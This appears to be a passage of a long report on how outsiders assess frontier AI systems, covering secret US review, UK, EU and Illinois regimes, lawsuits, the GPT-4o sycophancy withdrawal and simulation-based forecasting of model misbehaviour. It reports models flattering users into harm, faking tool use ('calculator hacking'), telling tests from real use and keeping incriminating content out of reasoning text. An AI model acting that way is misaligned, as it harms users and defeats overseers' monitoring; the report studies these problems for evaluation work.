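The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework on time, but would not say what was in it or who had seen it. The order had classified the cyber benchmark and the threshold for covered models, but not the framework. An official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026)). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* also lists Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia among the companies entitled to know the details.

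Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the framework's text under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. It wanted to know what the framework contains, which companies take part and what law it rests on (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In September the government produced 132 pages, which revealed the framework "very partly" (Marcus 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The group then narrowed its request to the essentials. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, despite an agreement reached in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

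The government refused to release the records but had to list what it was withholding, and that list was informative. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the list. The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July. Another 28 records are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a covered model. The earliest message dates from 25 June, so officials were already deciding who could use new models five weeks before they finished the framework for those decisions.

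The government withheld the framework partly under an exemption for classified national security information. But the official's remark in August implied that the framework was unclassified, although officials may have classified parts of it since. The government says the lists of partners come from companies' confidential customer lists. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these claims.

| Information | Government | Companies taking part | Public |
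|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the framework | Has it | Have the details | Knows its length, title and date |
| Threshold for a covered model | Sets it | Learn it "as appropriate" | Cannot see it |
| Trusted partners | Helps choose them | Receive the names | Cannot see the names |
| Results of the cyber tests | Has them | Learn them "as appropriate" | Has no right to them |

Some of this secrecy is easy to defend, because a published test of hacking ability could help attackers. But Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests that officials could keep such tests classified and still publish the rule that determines which models they review. Publishing the rule would reveal little to a hacker, and it would help a smaller developer that hasn't joined the framework work out whether the government expects to see its next model.

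Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the government treats companies equally. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving one political party early access to a new model before an election and refusing it to the other. There is no evidence that this has happened, but outsiders would have trouble noticing if it did, because the list of partners is secret.

### Britain, the European Union and Illinois

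The UK AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers, without the threat of fines. It had tested more than 30 systems by late 2025, and it has published much of what the public knows about Mythos Preview's hacking ability and about models that recognise when they are being tested. Britain has therefore told the public more than the United States has, despite having less power over the companies. But the institute chooses what to publish, and a developer could stop cooperating.

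Its access also depends on the US government. The June directive covered any foreign national, which on its face included British government testers. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists as unknown whether the American framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments.

The European Union has the strongest legal powers of the four. Its AI Act applies to providers of the most capable general-purpose models on the European market, and the code of practice sets out one way to comply. A company that signs the code's safety chapter agrees to have qualified independent evaluators test its model for each systemic risk, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control. It can skip outside evaluators if it can show that its model is no riskier than one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early and openly but found nobody qualified. The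 second exception could become important because there are so few evaluators.

The results go into a report for the European Commission's AI Office, and the public gets a summary where one is needed to reduce the risks. A company can decline to sign, as Meta did in 2025, but must then show in another way that it complies with the Act. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand access to a model for its own evaluation and to fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, it first got access to Mythos by agreement, as the British institute did. PPC Land reports that the Commission confirmed its agreement with Anthropic on 1 June, two months before these powers began.

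In July 2026, Illinois's governor signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which relies on independent auditors instead of government testers. Like earlier laws in California and New York, it makes large developers publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Its main addition is that a developer must hire an independent third party to audit its compliance every year, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The heaviest duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

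| | US framework | UK AISI | EU code and AI Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply? | Nobody, officially | Nobody | Providers of the most capable models, by signing the code or in another way | Mainly developers with revenue above $500 million |
| What do they show? | Covered models before release | Models, often before release | Risk assessments, with tests by independent evaluators | Compliance with their own safety framework and the law |
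| To whom? | Security agencies and other departments | The institute | The AI Office | An auditor they hire |
| What does the public see? | Almost nothing | Results the institute chooses to publish | Summaries, where needed | Safety frameworks and a report on each new model |
| Penalty | None in the order, but Commerce has used export controls | None | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
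| In force? | Since August 2026 | Testing since 2023 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | From January 2027, with audits from January 2028 |

The Illinois penalties and dates come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, which adds that only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. For the smallest company above the revenue threshold, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue. That is also about what Brundage and colleagues expect a second-level audit to cost, so a company might lose no money by ignoring the requirement for one year. But the fine for a later violation is higher, and few companies that sell to hospitals and banks would want the publicity. Still, the European maximum for a company with a turnover of €50 billion is €1.5 billion, which is too large to treat as an ordinary business expense.

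Congress could replace the federal arrangement with a statute. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, has not become law. The Center for American Progress calls it an early attempt to address some of the problems and wants Congress to go further by requiring disclosure and court review whenever a president restricts a model. Tech Policy Press describes other bills that would require independent audits and security tests, or make the Commerce Department tell congressional leaders about serious AI incidents.

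### Subpoenas and lawsuits

Investigators and courts can force companies to hand over evidence they would not volunteer. In mid-October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, and later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives.

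OpenAI can turn down its outside assessors' requests, but a company that refuses a subpoena has to persuade the agency or a judge that the demand is improper. Its executives can be prosecuted if they lie under oath. Governments can also subpoena former employees, and a confidentiality agreement generally doesn't excuse them from answering. This could matter for the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed, if an investigation ever covered the subjects they had worked on.

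Deception cases depend on comparing what a company told its customers with what it knew. METR made a similar comparison when it read both versions of Anthropic's August risk report, but it could do so only because Anthropic let it see the private one.

The suits against OpenAI depend on similar questions. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, particularly for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI says it has strong protections for young users. If the cases get past the early stages, the states can use discovery, the exchange of evidence before a trial, to ask for internal messages about what OpenAI's staff knew.

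Compulsory evidence also has drawbacks. It mostly concerns past events, and lawyers can argue for months over each request. Companies can withhold legal advice. Discovery has to be relevant to the claims, so a case about children's safety probably wouldn't reveal how OpenAI monitors its research agents. A subpoena is also better at obtaining existing records than at creating new evidence. If a company never tested for a danger, its files won't contain the result, and giving an evaluator access to the model would be more useful than having a lawyer search the files.

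The public doesn't automatically see what investigators get. Agencies usually keep subpoenaed documents confidential, judges often seal trade secrets, and a settlement can end a case before anyone presents the evidence in open court. Outsiders did at least learn more from Protect Democracy's suit, which produced a list of what the government was withholding, than they had by asking.

### Influence and legal access

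If assessors gain resources as the stakes rise, outsiders should have stronger legal rights to information about more influential systems. Some evidence supports this. The White House acted after Mythos Preview, and Illinois ties its heaviest duties to revenue. According to Dougherty (2026), lawmakers estimate that Illinois, California and New York together make up about 40% of the American AI market, so a large developer would find it hard to avoid their laws.

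Capability and wide use have attracted different kinds of attention. Mythos Preview, which was very capable but had few users, drew security agencies, which prefer to work in secret. ChatGPT's enormous audience drew consumer regulators, attorneys general and the families behind more than a dozen private suits, who have reasons to make their evidence public. Greater capability has therefore let governments see more, but it has less clearly done the same for independent assessors or the public.

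Companies object to the cost. Overlapping state laws can require several sets of lawyers and reports, and Anthropic has said the FTC's investigation could be expensive and force changes to its models. The revenue threshold in Illinois addresses much of this objection, since a $1 million audit is a small expense for a company that earns 500 times as much. A bigger problem may be that few people are qualified to do the work, and if they spend their time confirming that companies filed the right documents, they will have less time to test models.

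Weak standards are a more serious problem. An auditor in Illinois will check, among other things, whether a company followed its own safety framework. A company that promises a particular test before each release can fail, whereas one that promises "appropriate measures" will probably pass. The auditor also depends on the company for its fee and has no settled professional rules to cite if the company objects to a finding.

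Governments need better standards as well. After the June withdrawal, Anthropic pointed out that officials had no agreed way to decide when a bypass of a model's safeguards is serious enough to act on. It proposed scoring each bypass on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort an attack takes, and how easily someone could discover the technique. By Anthropic's own tests, Amazon's technique would score very low on the first criterion. Anthropic is not the ideal author of such a standard, because its own models had just been withdrawn, but the first criterion would have required officials to test Haiku 4.5 before they acted.

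These arrangements also neglect everyday harms. The American framework deals with cyberattacks, the European code focuses on systemic risks, and the Illinois audits deal with catastrophic ones. None would have covered the failures of Epic's sepsis tool. Existing medical product and consumer protection laws may be better suited to such failures, and compensating people afterward makes more sense for bad medical advice than for a pandemic. However, someone usually has to be harmed before a lawsuit can uncover anything.

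The Illinois audits will also start late, because the law doesn't require one until about 18 months after the governor's signature. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, as METR's November figures suggest, they will double five times in that period, and the first auditors will examine companies whose models can complete tasks 32 times as long as the ones legislators had in mind.

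## Learning from released systems: the GPT-4o withdrawal and tests built from real use

Lawsuits usually can't begin until somebody has been hurt, but assessors can also learn from a released system in time to test the next one better. Deployment feedback is evidence from a system's actual use that reaches assessors and changes later tests or decisions. A problem that arises in use must pass through seven steps before it changes a later test or decision, and the developer controls most of those steps.

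| Step | Who controls it | What outsiders can do by themselves |
|---|---|---|
| A problem occurs | The developer and its users | Use the product |
| Somebody records it | Mainly the developer, which keeps the logs | Ask users for copies of their conversations |
| Somebody notices it | Whoever reads the records | Follow complaints, news and lawsuits |
| It reaches an assessor | The developer, for anything in the logs | Collect cases from users |
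| It becomes a test | Any assessor with good examples | Write and publish a test |
| The test predicts how the next model behaves | Whoever has the model early and later learns the real rates | Test the model after release |
| The result changes a decision | The developer, and occasionally a government | Publicise the result |

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because it flattered people. OpenAI published a fairly frank account of what went wrong, and journalists later interviewed its staff, so outsiders can follow nearly every step of the case.

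### The GPT-4o withdrawal

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please its user at the expense of other goals. The updated GPT-4o praised users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model in training for the kind of reply that users marked with a thumbs-up, and people often like being agreed with. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

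OpenAI's tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good before release. So did an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version and OpenAI compared their reactions with other users'. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but its release process did not test for sycophancy, so the testers had no measurements to support their impression against the favourable results. OpenAI released the update and later admitted this was the wrong decision.

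OpenAI and some of its employees disagree about how much the testers understood. OpenAI says that the hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. But *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) cites three employees who said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. Four employees said that users in the A/B test were more likely to come back every day. On OpenAI's account, the company mainly needed a better test. If the employees are right, people had already identified the problem and managers preferred the usage figures, so a new test would help only if managers gave it more weight than they had given the testers.

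Every formal test had missed the fault, but wide use exposed it about two days after the update's release. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the withdrawal, says 500 million people use ChatGPT each week. Many of the most vocal users complained that the model was calling them geniuses. One user asked it, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and it replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, and began restoring an earlier version on Monday.

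More serious harm took much longer to surface. Sam Altman had received strange emails in March from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else ever had. OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence campaigns and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of self-harm or mental distress.

The withdrawal fixed only part of the problem. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, but Altman wrote that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic, and the March version was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. Adam Raine, a Californian teenager, began discussing suicide with the chatbot in March and died in April. The chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from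 telling his family.

### Whether the new test worked

After the withdrawal, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its release process and said that problems with a model's personality could now block a launch. It could have added such tests earlier, since its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

GPT-5, released in August 2025, was the first major model after the change. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports sycophancy scores on a fixed set of realistic messages, where lower is better. GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main version of GPT-5 scored 0.052, a fall of 64%. In early trials with real users, sycophantic replies fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones, so the test predicted the real improvement quite well.

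OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training GPT-5, so good results may partly mean that the model had learned what OpenAI's graders count as sycophancy. The outside evidence is reassuring, though it covers a slightly different question. Common Sense Media, a non-profit, and psychiatrists at Stanford compared the two models in October 2025. They found that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems but missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. A test that grades one reply at a time would tend to miss such patterns too.

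The improvement then came under commercial pressure. Some users found GPT-5 cold, and in October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with people. A memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Altman said that the company had dealt with the serious mental health problems, and OpenAI then let customers choose a friendlier personality. Altman may have been right, but this kind of evidence conflicts with the interests of a company that earns more when people use its chatbot more.

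OpenAI reported mental health results for its August 2026 update to GPT-5.6 in ChatGPT and, for the first time, results from dedicated tests of behaviour towards under-18s. The under-18 tests appeared sixteen months after Adam Raine's death. OpenAI ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings because most people use those.

Lawsuits provide little evidence about whether later models are better, because they mostly concern old conversations. *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) describes a case over GPT-4o that was in the news more than a year after the withdrawal. The Raine family's suit was heading for a jury in July 2026, according to Digitalic's *Sycophancy* (2026).

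### Tests built from real conversations

OpenAI now also tests new models on conversations that people have already had with older ones. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the procedure:

1. Pick random points in recent conversations with the current model. Remove identifying details and keep everything up to the user's latest message.
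2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Use an AI system to search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour nobody has seen before.
4. Use another AI system to count each known kind. Its rate in the simulation is the forecast of its rate after release.
5. After release, count the same things in real conversations and compare.

The last step is unusual because it lets people check the method's forecast against events and find it wrong, which they can't do with the scores most safety tests produce.

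#### How accurate the forecasts were

In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.4 in March 2026. They measured error by dividing the larger of the forecast and real rates by the smaller. The median error was a factor of 1.5, equivalent to forecasting 15 per 100,000 when the real rate is 10 per 100,000.

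For GPT-5.4, the team used a simulation to forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content and lying about the use of tools. They compared the forecasts with two simpler methods. The first used OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, chosen because they had caused trouble before. The simulation came closer to the real rate for 6 of the 9 kinds that both methods covered. The second method assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor. The simulation was more accurate than this assumption for only 11 of the 20 kinds, and no more accurate overall.

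The simulation did better on the 11 kinds whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. For 8 of them, it came closer to the actual rate than the assumption of no change did. Developers care most about such changes, but they can't identify them until the model is in use, so the overall result is probably the fairer guide to what the method adds before a release.

The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The team forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They traced most of the large errors to differences between the simulated and real systems, and say they have since fixed the likely main cause. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

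The GPT-5.4 results are also slightly less impressive than a real forecast. The researchers fixed their predictions before looking at the outcomes, but they had changed their method after GPT-5.4 was public. OpenAI's summary calls the predictions pre-registered and doesn't mention the change in method.

The search for new misbehaviour has succeeded once so far. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the search found it when the team later simulated that release. Because the fault was fairly common, the result is little evidence of how well the search would find a rare one.

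#### Whether models notice

UK AISI reported how often Claude Mythos 5.2 suspected it was being tested, but not how often it suspected this in real use. Williams and colleagues measured both for GPT-5.2, using the three measures below.

| Measure | Real use | Simulated use | Ordinary tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model, asked directly, says a conversation is a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99–100% |
| Its reasoning text mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–27% in alignment tests |
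| Its reasoning text discusses how somebody will check or score it | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.8–76% |

GPT-5.2 could therefore distinguish ordinary tests from real use almost perfectly, but could hardly distinguish simulated use from real use. The setup made simulated use somewhat harder to detect, because GPT-5.2 itself had written the earlier replies in each simulated conversation. In a real forecast, an older model writes those replies, and a new model might detect that they differ from what it would have written.

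#### Whether the method would have caught the flattery

Testing on real conversations would not have been enough to prevent the sycophantic GPT-4o release in April 2025. OpenAI's A/B test already used real conversations, but it measured what users liked, and they liked flattery. A simulation would have produced many sycophantic replies before release, but someone would still have had to count them as a fault. The categories OpenAI has published for this method include emotional reliance and mental health, but none has sycophancy in its name.

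The simulation also generates only one reply per conversation. OpenAI found in early experiments that generating more made little difference to its estimates. That may well be true for sexual content or calculator hacking, but the finding is a poor reason to expect the same for delusions that a chatbot encourages over several weeks.

#### Agents

Agents are harder to simulate because they act on things outside the conversation, such as files. Running an untested model on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict, so Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the responses of the agent's tools. They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's staff had given to its coding agent, Codex. At first, a model asked to pick the real version from a pair chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. After the team gave the simulator the original conversation,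 a copy of the code and examples of past tool responses, this rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing.

By September 2026 the method was part of OpenAI's case for releasing GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misalignment as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning text. Graders often need that text to recognise deception, so Astra may have received fewer flags partly because they missed some of its misbehaviour.

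### What outsiders get

The best material for such tests is private, and people have good reasons to want it to stay private. Two ChatGPT users have filed a proposed class action claiming that OpenAI misled them about privacy while outside contractors reviewed millions of conversations, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and left out temporary chats and business customers. These exclusions protect privacy, but they also mean the forecasts may not hold for the people left out.

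Developers can instead publish summaries of how people use their models, as Anthropic does with a system called Clio. A Claude model summarises each conversation without identifying details, and the system then groups similar summaries, labels the groups and discards any that come from too few people. Outsiders see a description of each group and its share of total use. An assessor might learn, for example, that many people ask for help with code or that some ask for emotional support, and can write tests to match. But outsiders can't read a conversation to check whether Claude handled it well. Discarding small groups also removes some of the rare failures that a safety assessor would most like to see.

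OpenAI has published similar figures. After releasing GPT-5, it estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, equivalent to about 560,000 people. Outsiders learned that the problem was large enough to study but did not get the means to study it.

#### Old public conversations as a substitute

Outsiders can also run OpenAI's method on public data. WildChat contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 with people who got free access to ChatGPT models in return for agreeing to publication. OpenAI's researchers had newer models write replies to about 100,000 of these conversations. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. About 64% of the time, the WildChat forecasts correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more.

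The forecasts are surprisingly good for such old material. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, also found that hiding the models' reasoning text from the grader made them only somewhat worse on average. But errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents' work, such as lying about tools, than for the rest. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations they sampled have at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting.

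Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies. Their ranking closely matched one from Petri, a tool Anthropic developed for finding serious misalignment in invented scenarios. An OpenAI model did the grading, so it may have favoured its own company's models. They also point out that the rankings might agree because both mostly reflect ordinary faults, in which case neither is much evidence about dangerous ones.

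Outsiders know that WildChat works this well only because OpenAI compared it with private data and published the result. They could not have checked this themselves. WildChat will probably stop working fairly soon, as more people hand their work to agents, and outsiders will not know when it does unless a developer repeats the comparison.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

OpenAI says its simulations can't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. Because of the 3/n bound, ruling out rarer failures by repeated sampling alone takes a very large number of trials. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to get more information from each trial.

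An ordinary test records only whether a model failed. Jones and colleagues measure how close it came. A model that refuses a dangerous request will still comply on some small fraction of attempts, and this probability, p, varies a great deal between requests. A few requests usually account for most of the danger, so the researchers look at how the highest values of p rise as they try more requests. They first convert each p into a score:

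ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Among the highest scores, they found a nearly straight-line relation between ψ and the logarithm of S, the share of requests that score higher:

ln S = aψ + b

The slope a is negative. They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. The worst of n requests should be roughly the one that only 1/n of all requests exceed, so they set S to 1/n and solve for the score:

ψₙ = −(ln n + b) / a

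Converting the score back into a probability gives

−ln pₙ = C × n^(−k), where k = −1/a and C = e^(b/a)

Every tenfold increase in n therefore divides −ln pₙ by the same number. Suppose the worst of 100 requests succeeds one time in a million, and the worst of 1,000 succeeds one time in 10,000. This increase in n shrinks −ln pₙ by a third, and the formula assumes that each further tenfold increase will also shrink it by a third.

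| Number of requests | Chance that the worst one succeeds |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1 million | 6.5% |

The first two rows are the invented measurements, and the rest are forecasts. A tester who tried each of the 1,000 requests once would almost certainly have seen no failures.

Failures that are rare on any single request also become likely over many requests. If request i has probability pᵢ of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure among n requests is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). For a thousand requests with a one-in-a-thousand chance each, that is about 63%.

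#### How well it works

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they forecast the worst of 90,000 requests from a sample of 900, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time, compared with 72% across all sample sizes. The method underestimated the danger in 34% of cases, while a simpler statistical method did so in 72%. It also worked on multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, though a model's choice between two written options may not match what it would do as an agent.

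A forecast that is off by a factor of ten, a large error for most purposes, may still be enough for a developer who only needs to know whether a failure will happen once a year or a thousand times a day. The largest forecasts covered a thousand times as many requests as the sample. Extending the trend line to billions of uses is a bigger step. The researchers think it should work but lacked the resources to check.

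To measure probabilities as low as one in a million without a million attempts, they mostly calculated how likely the model was to produce one particular harmful sentence. This takes little compute, but it leaves out every other way of giving the same instructions. It also requires access to the model's word probabilities, which Charnock and colleagues include only from their second level up.

Later methods start from a version of the model that fails more often. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, alter a model's activations to make it less safe, collect its failures, and calculate how likely the original model would have been to produce them. With 500 samples, they can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, blend a small open model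 with a version that no longer refuses, measure how often each blend complies, and extend the trend back to the original. An outsider could use either method on an open model. For a closed model, they would need the developer to provide either the unsafe version or enough access to make one.

#### When people use a model differently

All these forecasts depend on which requests go into the sample. Jones and colleagues assume that future requests will resemble past ones and differ only in number. Pernice and Aranguri suggest that the regular pattern they found may come more from the mix of requests than from the model. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) gives this worry some support, because its estimates of how often requests make a model waste large amounts of computing vary substantially with the mix of prompts.

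The assumption seems to have held reasonably well between OpenAI's releases in 2025 and 2026, since changes in what people asked threw off the GPT-5.4 forecasts by no more than about 2.5-fold. It held less well before the GPT-4o withdrawal. OpenAI wrote afterwards that people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year before. A sample from 2024 would have contained too few such conversations, and no formula could have made up for the missing ones. Attackers are a harder case, because they deliberately look for requests unlike any that a developer has tested.

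### Harms that arrive late, or only once

Users spotted GPT-4o's flattery in two days because they could see it in the replies. Somebody who slowly becomes dependent on a chatbot may not recognize the chatbot's role, and a doctor may not either. Even when researchers find a link between chatbot use and poor health, it can be hard to interpret. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people for a month and found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used ChatGPT more. OpenAI's estimate of 560,000 users with possible psychosis or mania also doesn't show how many people ChatGPT harmed, because some of them would have been ill without it.

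The model has often been replaced by the time anyone has sorted this out. The Raine family sued in August 2025, the month in which GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default. OpenAI's simulation study covers four releases in about eight months, so evidence that takes half a year to arrive may describe a model several versions old. Such evidence is still useful because, for many kinds of misbehaviour, GPT-5.4's rates were close to those of the model before it, which is also why the assumption of no change was so hard to improve on. Old evidence is least useful for faults that a new model introduces, such as GPT-5.1's calculator hacking.

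Waiting for evidence from use is unacceptable for the most severe failures, because even the first could kill thousands of people. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. If the released system handles a billion conversations a day, the same failure would happen about a hundred times on the first day.

Assessors can learn from near misses instead, as aviation authorities do. OpenAI now monitors all of GPT-6 Astra's tool use in its public products for signs of misalignment, which should produce a record of near misses. That record belongs to OpenAI, and someone still has to act on it. OpenAI was slow to act on near misses before the attack on Hugging Face.
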